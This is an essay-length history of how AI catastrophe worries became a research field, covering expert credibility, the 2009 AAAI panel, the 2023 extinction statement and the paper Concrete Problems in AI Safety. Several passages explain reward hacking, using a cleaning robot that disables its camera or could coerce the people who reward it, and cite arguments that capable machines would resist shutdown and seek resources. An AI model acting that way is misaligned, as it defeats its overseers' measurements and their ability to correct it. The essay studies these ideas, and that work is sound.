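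### A field with its own credibility problem

AI researchers had damaged their own credibility with confident forecasts. *Overly Optimistic AI Claims* includes Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

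The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert defended the field in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter titled "Liars?" about whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. One section of that chapter is titled "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates".

Then AI lost much of its funding. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and agencies stopped funding most of it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support shrank to a few universities. Another boom in AI, this time in programs that imitated specialists' decisions, collapsed at the end of the 1980s. The introduction to *Artificial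 Intelligence*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, noted that the harshest critics questioned whether AI deserved to be called a science. Some researchers began to describe their work as machine learning or knowledge-based systems instead.

A field in this position had good reason to avoid talk of superhuman machines. To a sceptical funder, a warning that AI will take over also implies that AI will work spectacularly well, which researchers had promised before. *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, a hostile essay in boundary 2, accuses AI's champions of distracting attention from their failures by raising the stakes, warning of superintelligence instead of promising artificial intelligence.

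There is little direct evidence that researchers kept quiet to protect their funding, since few people would write such a thing down. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to AI risk, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recalls a later case in which senior researchers, worried about the effect on funding, contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI. Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares some sceptics to climate change deniers. The funding cuts also can't explain Samuel's refutation, which came years before them. They better explain why the field showed so little interest in Good's proposal of 1970.

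### Survival outside the universities

Enthusiasts kept discussing AI catastrophe. The extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, started a mailing list in 1991. Its members worked out many ideas that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public. But, as Muehlhauser notes, subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders couldn't read or criticize them.

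Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He first wanted to build superintelligence quickly, but later decided that a machine with the wrong goals would be lethal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Much of the debate took place on the blog Overcoming Bias and, from 2009, on the forum LessWrong. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which brought the subject into a university, though among philosophers and not in a computer science department.

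This independence let people work for years on a question that an AI department would probably not have funded. It also hurt their credibility. They published little in AI journals, so AI researchers could keep up with their own literature and still ignore them. They developed a private vocabulary, and most of them were not trained in AI. The word "Singularity" associated them with Kurzweil, who used it for a future of near-limitless abundance and life extension. The Singularity Institute dropped the word in 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

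The two communities had little contact. When the main professional society for AI published its view of the danger in 2009, at least one LessWrong contributor learned of it only later, from another website.

### The AAAI panel

That society was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members were leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, who later made the comparison to overpopulation on Mars. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the panel.

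AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about losing control of computer-based intelligences, and to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. The members worked by email and phone for several months, and most met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly to recall the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA. But they stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium, while progress in AI had been gradual and even disappointing.

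In the interim report published that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted to shift attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", such as privacy, legal liability and criminals' use of AI.

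Horvitz and Selman did report a shared view among panel members that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The panel was therefore willing to study part of Wiener's problem, which it called verification. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

The report is boundary-work mainly because of how it describes the people who were worried. Horvitz and Selman attributed the concerns to "lay people", science-fiction writers and futurists, and contrasted them with a "panel of experts". AAAI's instructions to the panel had named Good, a statistician, as a source of the intelligence explosion idea. The interim report mentions the idea without naming him, and the only people it names in connection with these ideas are Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov. It recommends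 sharing the reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely with the public but never gives them, so readers learn that experts are comfortable and have to trust their judgment. This fits the third of Gieryn's purposes, protecting a profession's autonomy, and here AI's professional body was doing it in an official document.

The reassurance didn't spread widely. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a July 2009 *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In 2012 a scholarly volume on the singularity reprinted the document, still as an interim report.

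### Were researchers only responding to weak evidence?

Perhaps AI researchers ignored the danger simply because they had little evidence for it. Good's date of 1978 had passed without an intelligence explosion, and Simon's deadlines had passed too. Even in 2005, the self-driving car Stanley "drove around 'blind'", as Selman later put it in *Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers who had spent years getting a robot to recognize a chair had first-hand reasons to doubt that machines would soon outwit humanity.

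Selman's later account supports this explanation. About five years after the panel, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. If researchers had only been protecting their field's reputation, better image recognition should have made little difference to them.

But weak evidence explains only part of the researchers' response. It justifies giving catastrophe a low probability or a distant date, but it doesn't refute the claim that catastrophe is possible, and Wiener's argument about badly specified goals never depended on a date. Nor does it explain why the panel announced its comfort without giving reasons. Selman also recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist, which is a judgement about who was speaking and how. "Outside AI" was also inaccurate for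 the earliest warnings, since Turing and Wiener had helped to create the ideas on which AI was built.

The silence after 1970 can also be explained without a motive, since busy researchers ignore most speculative papers. Most likely, poor evidence made catastrophe seem remote, while AI's damaged reputation and the people associated with the idea gave researchers little reason to reconsider it. When Selman proposed building safeguards into AI systems, he listed "Friendly AI by design" beside the name of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Yudkowsky had used the term "Friendly AI" in the title of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

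## Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

In 2009 the AAAI panel could present people who worried about AI catastrophe as outsiders and those who didn't as experts. By 2023 that division no longer held. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning of human extinction, while Yann LeCun dismissed the idea. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large networks of artificial neurons behind nearly all recent AI. That qualification alone therefore couldn't settle whose view was more credible.

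### Kinds of expertise

Politicians often have to decide technical questions before scientists agree on them, so they need a way to choose whom to listen to. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, proposed choosing people by what they can do. They distinguished *contributory expertise*, which is knowing enough to contribute to the science of a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is knowing enough to discuss it interestingly with the people who do. A book review in *American Scientist* uses Collins as the model of an interactional expert. After years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he can pass for an expert in conversation, but he can't run their experiments or work through the mathematics.

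Formal qualifications matter little in this scheme. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater there that government scientists didn't, so Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They give scientists who speak outside their own field no more authority than any other citizen. They add that such scientists often feel more certain than the specialists, because they learn about a dispute from summaries that leave out the doubts.

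Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so nobody has contributory expertise in one. Predictions about such a machine also draw on several fields. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether training gives a system the goals its makers intended. Philosophy and decision theory are more relevant to whether a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. Whether companies and governments would notice trouble and stop in time is a question about institutions. Estimating when any of this might happen requires forecasting, which is a separate skill.

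Another of Collins and Evans's categories, *referred expertise*, might cover the people who build AI. The manager of a big physics project usually can't do original work in every specialism involved, but has done some in a related one and so knows what it takes. By analogy, people who build today's AI have referred expertise about future AI, and it is worth more the more closely the two resemble each other. So builders have a better claim to expertise than physicists on the technical parts of the forecast.

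People also have to choose which fields are relevant before they can pick experts within them, and Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose the fields. Much of the argument over who is an expert on AI catastrophe has been about that choice.

### The celebrity warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press, covers the warnings that followed. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and compared developing it to "summoning the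 demon". Hawking said that full AI could end the human race.

That summer Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates both recommended. Bostrom developed Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He also argued that, whatever its goal, a machine would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Much of this argument is conceptual, and philosophers are trained to assess such arguments. But it also depends on how fast AI could improve and whether real systems would pursue goals so single-mindedly, and AI researchers could reasonably say that they knew more about those questions.

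The famous speakers rarely went into this much detail. After Musk told a meeting of American state governors in 2017 that AI was an existential risk, the philosopher Don Howard complained that people seldom spelled the argument out. He reconstructed it in *Apocalyptomania* as a fear that superhuman machines would decide to keep people as pets or to exterminate them as a threat. In Bostrom's argument, the machine does not need to see people in either way. Luke Muehlhauser had listed a similar misunderstanding in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The worry, he wrote, was that a machine would wipe people out as a side effect of using all available resources for its task. Famous speakers brought the warning to a much larger audience, but many of the people who then responded were addressing a cruder version of it.

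### "Expanding experts" and governments

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines how governments were affected by "expanding experts", scientists who use prestige earned in one field to become spokespeople in another. Galanos compiled a chronology of press warnings from 2014 to 2018 and looked for traces of them in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The study concludes that the warnings influenced those documents and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis, adds that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robotics often cited Stephen Hawking.

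A chronology can show that officials cited Hawking after he spoke, but it is weaker evidence that he changed what they wrote, since officials who already want to regulate a technology may look for a famous name to quote. The category fits some of the speakers better than others. Hawking is a clear case, but Musk had no core scientific field to branch out from, and Russell was speaking about his own. *The Independent* put only Hawking's name in its headline, so readers could easily overlook Russell, the only career AI researcher among the four authors.

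Specialists were also absent partly by choice. In 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI might change human thought and values. Oren Etzioni, who led a large AI institute in Seattle, replied, "do you want to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War?" LeCun said people like Kissinger dominated the subject because researchers avoided speculative predictions "to preserve their credibility as serious scientists", and he saw nothing wrong with researchers doing so. If he was right, officials who wanted to hear from AI researchers about catastrophe would have had trouble finding any willing to talk. Kissinger later made the same argument with two co-authors, one of them a computer scientist, which answered the complaint about credentials.

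Some researchers did reply on the substance. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to Elon Musk's call for regulation, arguing that nobody could foresee the scenario Musk wanted to regulate.

### A specialist in the wrong kind of AI

Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so he was plainly an insider. He began speaking publicly about losing control of AI in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared. That same year, Krueger began a master's degree in a deep learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) recalls that people around him there dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach of programming a machine with explicit rules and logic.

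A version of this complaint is reasonable. Someone who has spent a career on explicit reasoning may misjudge how a network trained on data will behave, and Russell's warnings assumed a machine with a definite objective, which a trained network may not have. But the label fitted Russell badly, because in 2000 he and Andrew Ng had published methods for a machine to infer the goal behind observed behaviour, which is a machine-learning problem. His main point, which Wiener had made long before, was about badly specified goals, and it also applies to a network that learns from rewards.

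The researchers who dismissed Krueger had only recently been outsiders themselves. At a summer program in 2009, he heard a professor repeat the conventional view that neural networks "don't work".

Krueger went to Montreal hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, and concluded that most of them hadn't thought about it. He remembers Bengio blaming the public's fears on too much science fiction, and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Around the start of 2015, Bengio sent the laboratory's mailing list a radio interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger's objection started a thread of 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

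A memoir like this can show that such arguments took place and roughly how one participant felt about them, but not how common they were. People rarely remember their opponents' arguments in their strongest form. Krueger also wrote it as a campaigner who has asked a Canadian parliamentary committee for immediate action to slow or pause AI.

Krueger told the committee that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. But in the email he reproduces from the thread, he had written that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". The email is stronger evidence than his memory, though both statements could be true of different people or different years. Still, the supervisor answered the student 11 times, and so wasn't treating the student's claim as fringe.

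### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison of the danger to overpopulation on Mars implies that the danger is remote and that nobody is doing much to bring it about. In a 2023 survey of sceptical arguments, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the second implication. According to the reply, companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The reply doesn't address how far off the danger is.

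Michael Littman, another computer scientist, made a better case for waiting. He compared work on the safety of human-level AI to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". This is a practical objection to making such work a priority now, and someone who thinks the danger is real could agree with it. But if future AI resembles present systems, engineers can start on those, as some did from 2016.

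In September 2016, a panel of 17 specialists, most of them in AI, published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford University project that Eric Horvitz had started as a successor to his 2009 AAAI panel. The 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Unlike the earlier panel, it gave a reason: nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon.

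By using the word "imminent", the AI100 panel rejected a claim about timing that two of the most prominent worriers, Muehlhauser and Bostrom, didn't make. Muehlhauser had written in 2014 that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin early because they thought that work would take decades.

### 2023

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March, Hinton and Bengio shortened their estimates of how soon AI might match or surpass people. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital network can each study different data and then share everything they have learned, which brains can't do.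 He had come to suspect that this made digital networks the better kind of intelligence. Bengio had thought human-level AI might be decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might be only years away, with no known method of keeping it under control.

Neither man needed a new argument that catastrophe was possible, since Good, Bostrom and Bengio's own student had already supplied several. A large part of the case for not worrying had been that the danger was far off. When people who gave that reason change their minds as the danger comes closer, that is some evidence that they meant it.

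LeCun had reasons for scepticism besides thinking the danger was far off. Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, reported that he called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous". In 2018 he had suggested that greater intelligence, if anything, goes with less desire to take over. He also thought that language models understood too little of the physical world to lead to human-level AI. Russell replied to the point about desire that a machine doesn't need to want to dominate to be dangerous, because any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, both of which help it finish its task. Contributory expertise in deep learning doesn't settle this disagreement, which is partly about where current methods lead and partly about how a goal-directed machine more capable than people would behave, and nobody had yet observed such a machine.

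Two public letters that spring collected many such judgements. In March more than a thousand people, including Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the second, a one-sentence statement of 22 words that Krueger says he initiated. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that they chose "risk of extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things to different people.

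That sentence contains no mechanism, probability or date, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of three leading AI companies, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. A list like this is hard to use as expert testimony, because readers can't tell which signatories had examined which part of the question. But it was very effective against the claim that no serious researcher was worried, and signing it carried less risk of ridicule than speaking alone. *AI #14*, a newsletter published that week, noted that "no one laughed" when someone again raised extinction at the White House.

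Critics could hardly call Hinton an amateur or a specialist in the wrong kind of AI, so they now needed other objections. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. Others questioned the companies' motives. Critics could still use credentials against some individuals. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, ranked Yudkowsky eighth of 11 people by citations and called his views "objectively fringe". Judging people by citations also means giving great weight to Bengio, whom Krueger describes as the most cited scientist of all time.

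### Changing one's mind because of AI progress

Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, attended a 2019 dinner where OpenAI discussed the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. He went to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He later wrote in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he had been right about GPT-2, which did no damage, but "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better argument.

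The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also publicly revised his estimates of when AI will match or exceed people. Patel interviews AI researchers for a living, which is a good way to acquire interactional expertise. But in *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and Evans warn that invoking the concept doesn't by itself entitle an outsider to intervene in technical disputes.

Rapid progress is strong evidence about timing, and it counts against LeCun's low opinion of language models. It is much weaker evidence about whether a highly capable system would resist control. Public changes of mind are also a biased sample, because people seldom announce that their views have stayed the same.

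Some of the changes have more to do with feeling than with argument. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum user writes that one of Yudkowsky's essays convinced them intellectually in 2022, but the risk didn't feel real until an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### The argument from eminent authority

Politicians have relied on these endorsements. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it would be "mad" to ignore the dangers, because winners of Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards who had built the technology were warning of extinction. A former defence secretary likewise cited leading AI scientists and company heads in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The full argument is that leading AI scientists warn of extinction, are experts on the matter and have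 no motive to mislead, so governments should treat the danger as serious.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun does not, and surveys find a wide range of opinion among researchers. Goldsmith also named Sam Altman to support the claim that leading scientists give this warning, but Altman is known for running OpenAI, not for research. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, a year after his warning, which added to his prestige but provided no new information about AI.

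The premise easiest to challenge is that these scientists are experts on AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2014 that AI scientists are experts at building things such as search engines and self-driving cars, not at long-term forecasting, and that their record of predicting AI progress was mixed at best. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces their habit of bold prediction to the field's early days and blames it partly on vague theory and partly on opportunism. Many of the 25 British specialists Galanos interviewed admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to win funding. Predicting how armies, companies and voters would respond to superhuman machines is even further from an AI researcher's training than predicting AI progress.

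The argument that AI scientists can't foresee the distant future is a good objection to a percentage or a date from Hinton. It has less force against the claim that catastrophe is possible, because a builder of neural networks doesn't need to be a forecaster to know that engineers can't reliably read a network's goals from its internal numbers. The objection also applies to reassurances from LeCun and the AI100 report. Muehlhauser himself concluded that people should distrust confident claims in both directions.

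Collins and Evans think ordinary people can judge whether a claim looks suspiciously self-serving, even when they can't follow the science. Hinton and Bengio do well on that test, since Hinton gave up his job at Google and both men cast doubt on the value of their life's work. The motives of company heads are harder to judge. Hundreds of signatures on a one-sentence statement also count for less than hundreds of separate investigations would, because the signatories read one another's work and some had trained or collaborated with others.

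What remains is enough to support Goldsmith's conclusion if he meant only that governments shouldn't dismiss the danger without examining it. When several of the people best placed to understand a technology say it could kill everyone, and equally qualified colleagues disagree, a government has good reason to examine the arguments on both sides. But it can't infer from these experts' eminence how likely the catastrophe is, or whether to ban superintelligence or only test the largest models. The choice between a ban and testing is political, and Collins and Evans would give a Turing Award winner the same standing in it as any other citizen.

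## How a speculative danger became a research subject

Prominent supporters can get a warning discussed, but a research field also needs questions that people can make progress on, journals that publish the answers and employers who pay for the work. Research on AI catastrophe began to gain these between 2015 and 2017, partly because its promoters learned to describe the danger in terms that sceptical colleagues could accept.

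### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark as president and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among its founders. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan for a long weekend. The institute promised in its programme (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015) that no journalists would attend and that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. Professors could therefore discuss superintelligence with little risk of appearing in a sensational news story.

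The organizing committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. That panel had included no one from the institutes most concerned with loss of control. In Puerto Rico, Selman and Bostrom spoke in the same session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its panellists included Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind.

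The Future of Life Institute's open letter that month, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than the session title. It recommended research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all signed it, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bengio was playing down the danger when talking to his own laboratory at about that time, and he could sign the letter without contradicting himself.

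The accompanying list of research questions, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), appeared in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year. AAAI, the society whose panel had reassured the public in 2009, was now publishing a research agenda on the subject in its own magazine.

Musk pledged $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, although the letter doesn't use the phrase "AI safety". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 teams won a total of about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, supplied $1,186,000. One project, at Yudkowsky's institute, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others were about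 getting AI systems to explain their decisions or about AI's economic effects. The largest publicized award, £1 million, went to Bostrom's institute and a similar centre at Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

It's hard to know what the applicants believed. A computer scientist who wanted money for explainable AI could apply without expecting superintelligence. The money also came from private donors, not from a national science agency. But the winners included AAAI's president and a past president, and they accepted money from a program that openly connected itself with Musk's and Hawking's warnings. *Terminator Genisys* opened the week of the announcement, and Tegmark helped the winners keep some distance from the films by saying that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues.

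### The robot that closes its eyes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to turn the worry into ordinary computer science. It was about "accidents", defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design of real AI systems. Two of the six co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and one of the 2015 grants supported Christiano.

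"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had programmed it to avoid breaking vases, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might fail on a factory floor after training in an office, or throw away someone's phone because it couldn't ask people about every item. The fifth problem, reward hacking, most resembles the old stories about wishes that come true too literally.

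Designers often train a machine such as a cleaning robot by giving it a numerical reward and letting it find whatever behaviour earns the most. They want a clean office, but the robot can detect messes only through its camera, so suppose they deduct a point each minute for every mess the camera shows. The office has ten messes, and the robot can clear one a minute. If it cleans, it loses nine points in the first minute, eight in the second, and 45 in total. If it switches off the camera at once, it loses none. A program that learns by trial and error and happens to try both will learn to switch off the camera. The learning has worked correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure.

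The obvious fixes have problems too. If the robot earns a point for each mess it clears, it can create messes to clear. Capping the total reward doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. The designers could leave a deliberate loophole and shut the machine down if it exploits it, but Amodei and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently capable machine might recognize the trap and cheat somewhere else.

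They then applied the same reasoning to more powerful machines. Something physical, such as a sensor, a chip or a person giving approval, has to compute the reward, and a machine with enough freedom to act could interfere with it. When the reward depends on a person, the machine may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward". This point is close to Wiener's argument of 1960 and to part of Bostrom's book, but it takes up only one sentence of the paper, in a list of six sources of reward hacking.

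"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, recast the danger as a set of engineering faults and suggested experiments for studying them. It noted that developers of present systems can often find such faults in testing and fix them. It left out Bostrom's worry that a sufficiently capable machine would prevent the repair, so people might not get a second chance. Readers could accept everything the paper said about cleaning robots and still reject Bostrom's claim, which is a large part of why the paper was so easy to accept.

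The omission was deliberate. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents weren't necessary and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog. Near its end, Amodei and colleagues' paper lists the institutes run by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's colleagues under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasts them with its own "empirical study of practical safety problems". This is boundary-work, though of a generous kind, since the paper cites those institutes' research and adopts several of their problems. Amodei and colleagues discarded the futurists' scenario but kept its mechanism, whereas nanotechnologists had kept Drexler's word without his machines.

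Amodei gave his reasons in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but believed that researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should "for now" keep to systems like those already built. His interest began with speech recognizers that failed on unfamiliar accents and with Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. So the modest framing seems to have been partly sincere, not just tactful.

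It also suited AI researchers. Conn had watched that summer's White House symposia on AI, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues but brought up control and transparency as soon as they described their own work. They seemed willing to study the problem as long as it wasn't called superintelligence. Russell founded a Berkeley centre for the subject the same year.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

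The next meeting, at Asilomar in January 2017, suggests that warnings about AI could sometimes mention extinction and still be respectable. The organizers collected proposed principles, revised them with the participants and then polled them. Each of the 23 principles they kept had support from at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Most concern familiar matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. But the twenty-first in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" should be "commensurate with their expected impact", and the next is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls.

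Expected impact depends on probability, so someone who thought the probability was practically zero could sign in good conscience. The principle about future capabilities likewise calls only for avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits when there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked it because he thought it hinted that superintelligence was imminent and drew attention away from job losses. He was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself. Such an attack would be an AI catastrophe by most definitions, but Weld considered the two dangers separate subjects.

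The institute says 1,200 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The 90% figure covers people who attended a conference about beneficial AI, so it isn't a poll of the profession. Still, leading researchers meeting at the same site eight years earlier had recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

### What "AI safety" means

The letter and the 2016 paper avoided specifying how bad an accident might be, so people could agree that AI safety mattered while meaning different things by it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field as one that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. It names *Concrete Problems* as the landmark paper, although Amodei and colleagues had chosen problems they considered "ready for experimentation today".

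In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer the simplest definition, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk, including a tendency to describe the field in terms of catastrophe. Under the definition, an engineer who removes racial bias from hiring software works on AI safety as much as someone who studies whether machines resist shutdown.

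The choice affects who can claim the field's money and jobs. Shazeda Ahmed, now a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out in Overthink's *Episode 101* that people had studied biased hiring tools and face recognition errors in policing for many years before a community adopted the name "AI safety". Amodei's example of the photo software would fit either field. People who work on present harms have some reason to resent a name that seems to cover their work but often excludes it, and this resentment contributed to a wider split between AI safety and AI ethics.

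A broad name creates the opposite problem for people who fear extinction, because a company can truthfully say it employs many safety researchers when most of them are stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to sort the community's writing into "abstract" risk, such as an unaligned superintelligence, and "tangible" risk, such as criminals using current systems to write malware. It found that discussion shifted toward tangible risk after ChatGPT's release.

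### A closed community?

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. They published the result in 2024 in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, whose editors were openly critical of the industry (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The five researchers argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups included effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers.

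The researchers observed the community in four places, and treated each as a mechanism by which it sustains itself and spreads its ideas:

- Web forums and career advice recruit people. The advice site 80,000 Hours, for example, lists jobs at AI companies that it thinks could reduce existential risk.
- Forecasting produces dates and probabilities for advanced AI.
- Research papers turn the concern into technical problems. Members often post them on forums, without peer review, and others build on them within days.
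- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community considers important.

These mechanisms reinforce one another. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take a job through the careers site, and write a paper that the next forecaster cites. If everyone involved started from the same mistaken assumption, they might all fail to notice. Members also spread into companies, universities and policy organizations. According to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, this "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

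The study's starting point may make the field look more closed than it is. Ahmed said the team started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed with his exchange in 2022. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, so a sample that starts with his grants will include effective altruists. Ahmed is also a committed critic, who in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes "a pretty niche set of ideas" that has captured policymakers' imaginations.

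But people sympathetic to the field have made similar complaints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a small group of donors funds much of the research and training, and that many researchers in the San Francisco area share offices, houses and relationships. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is one of those donors and has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

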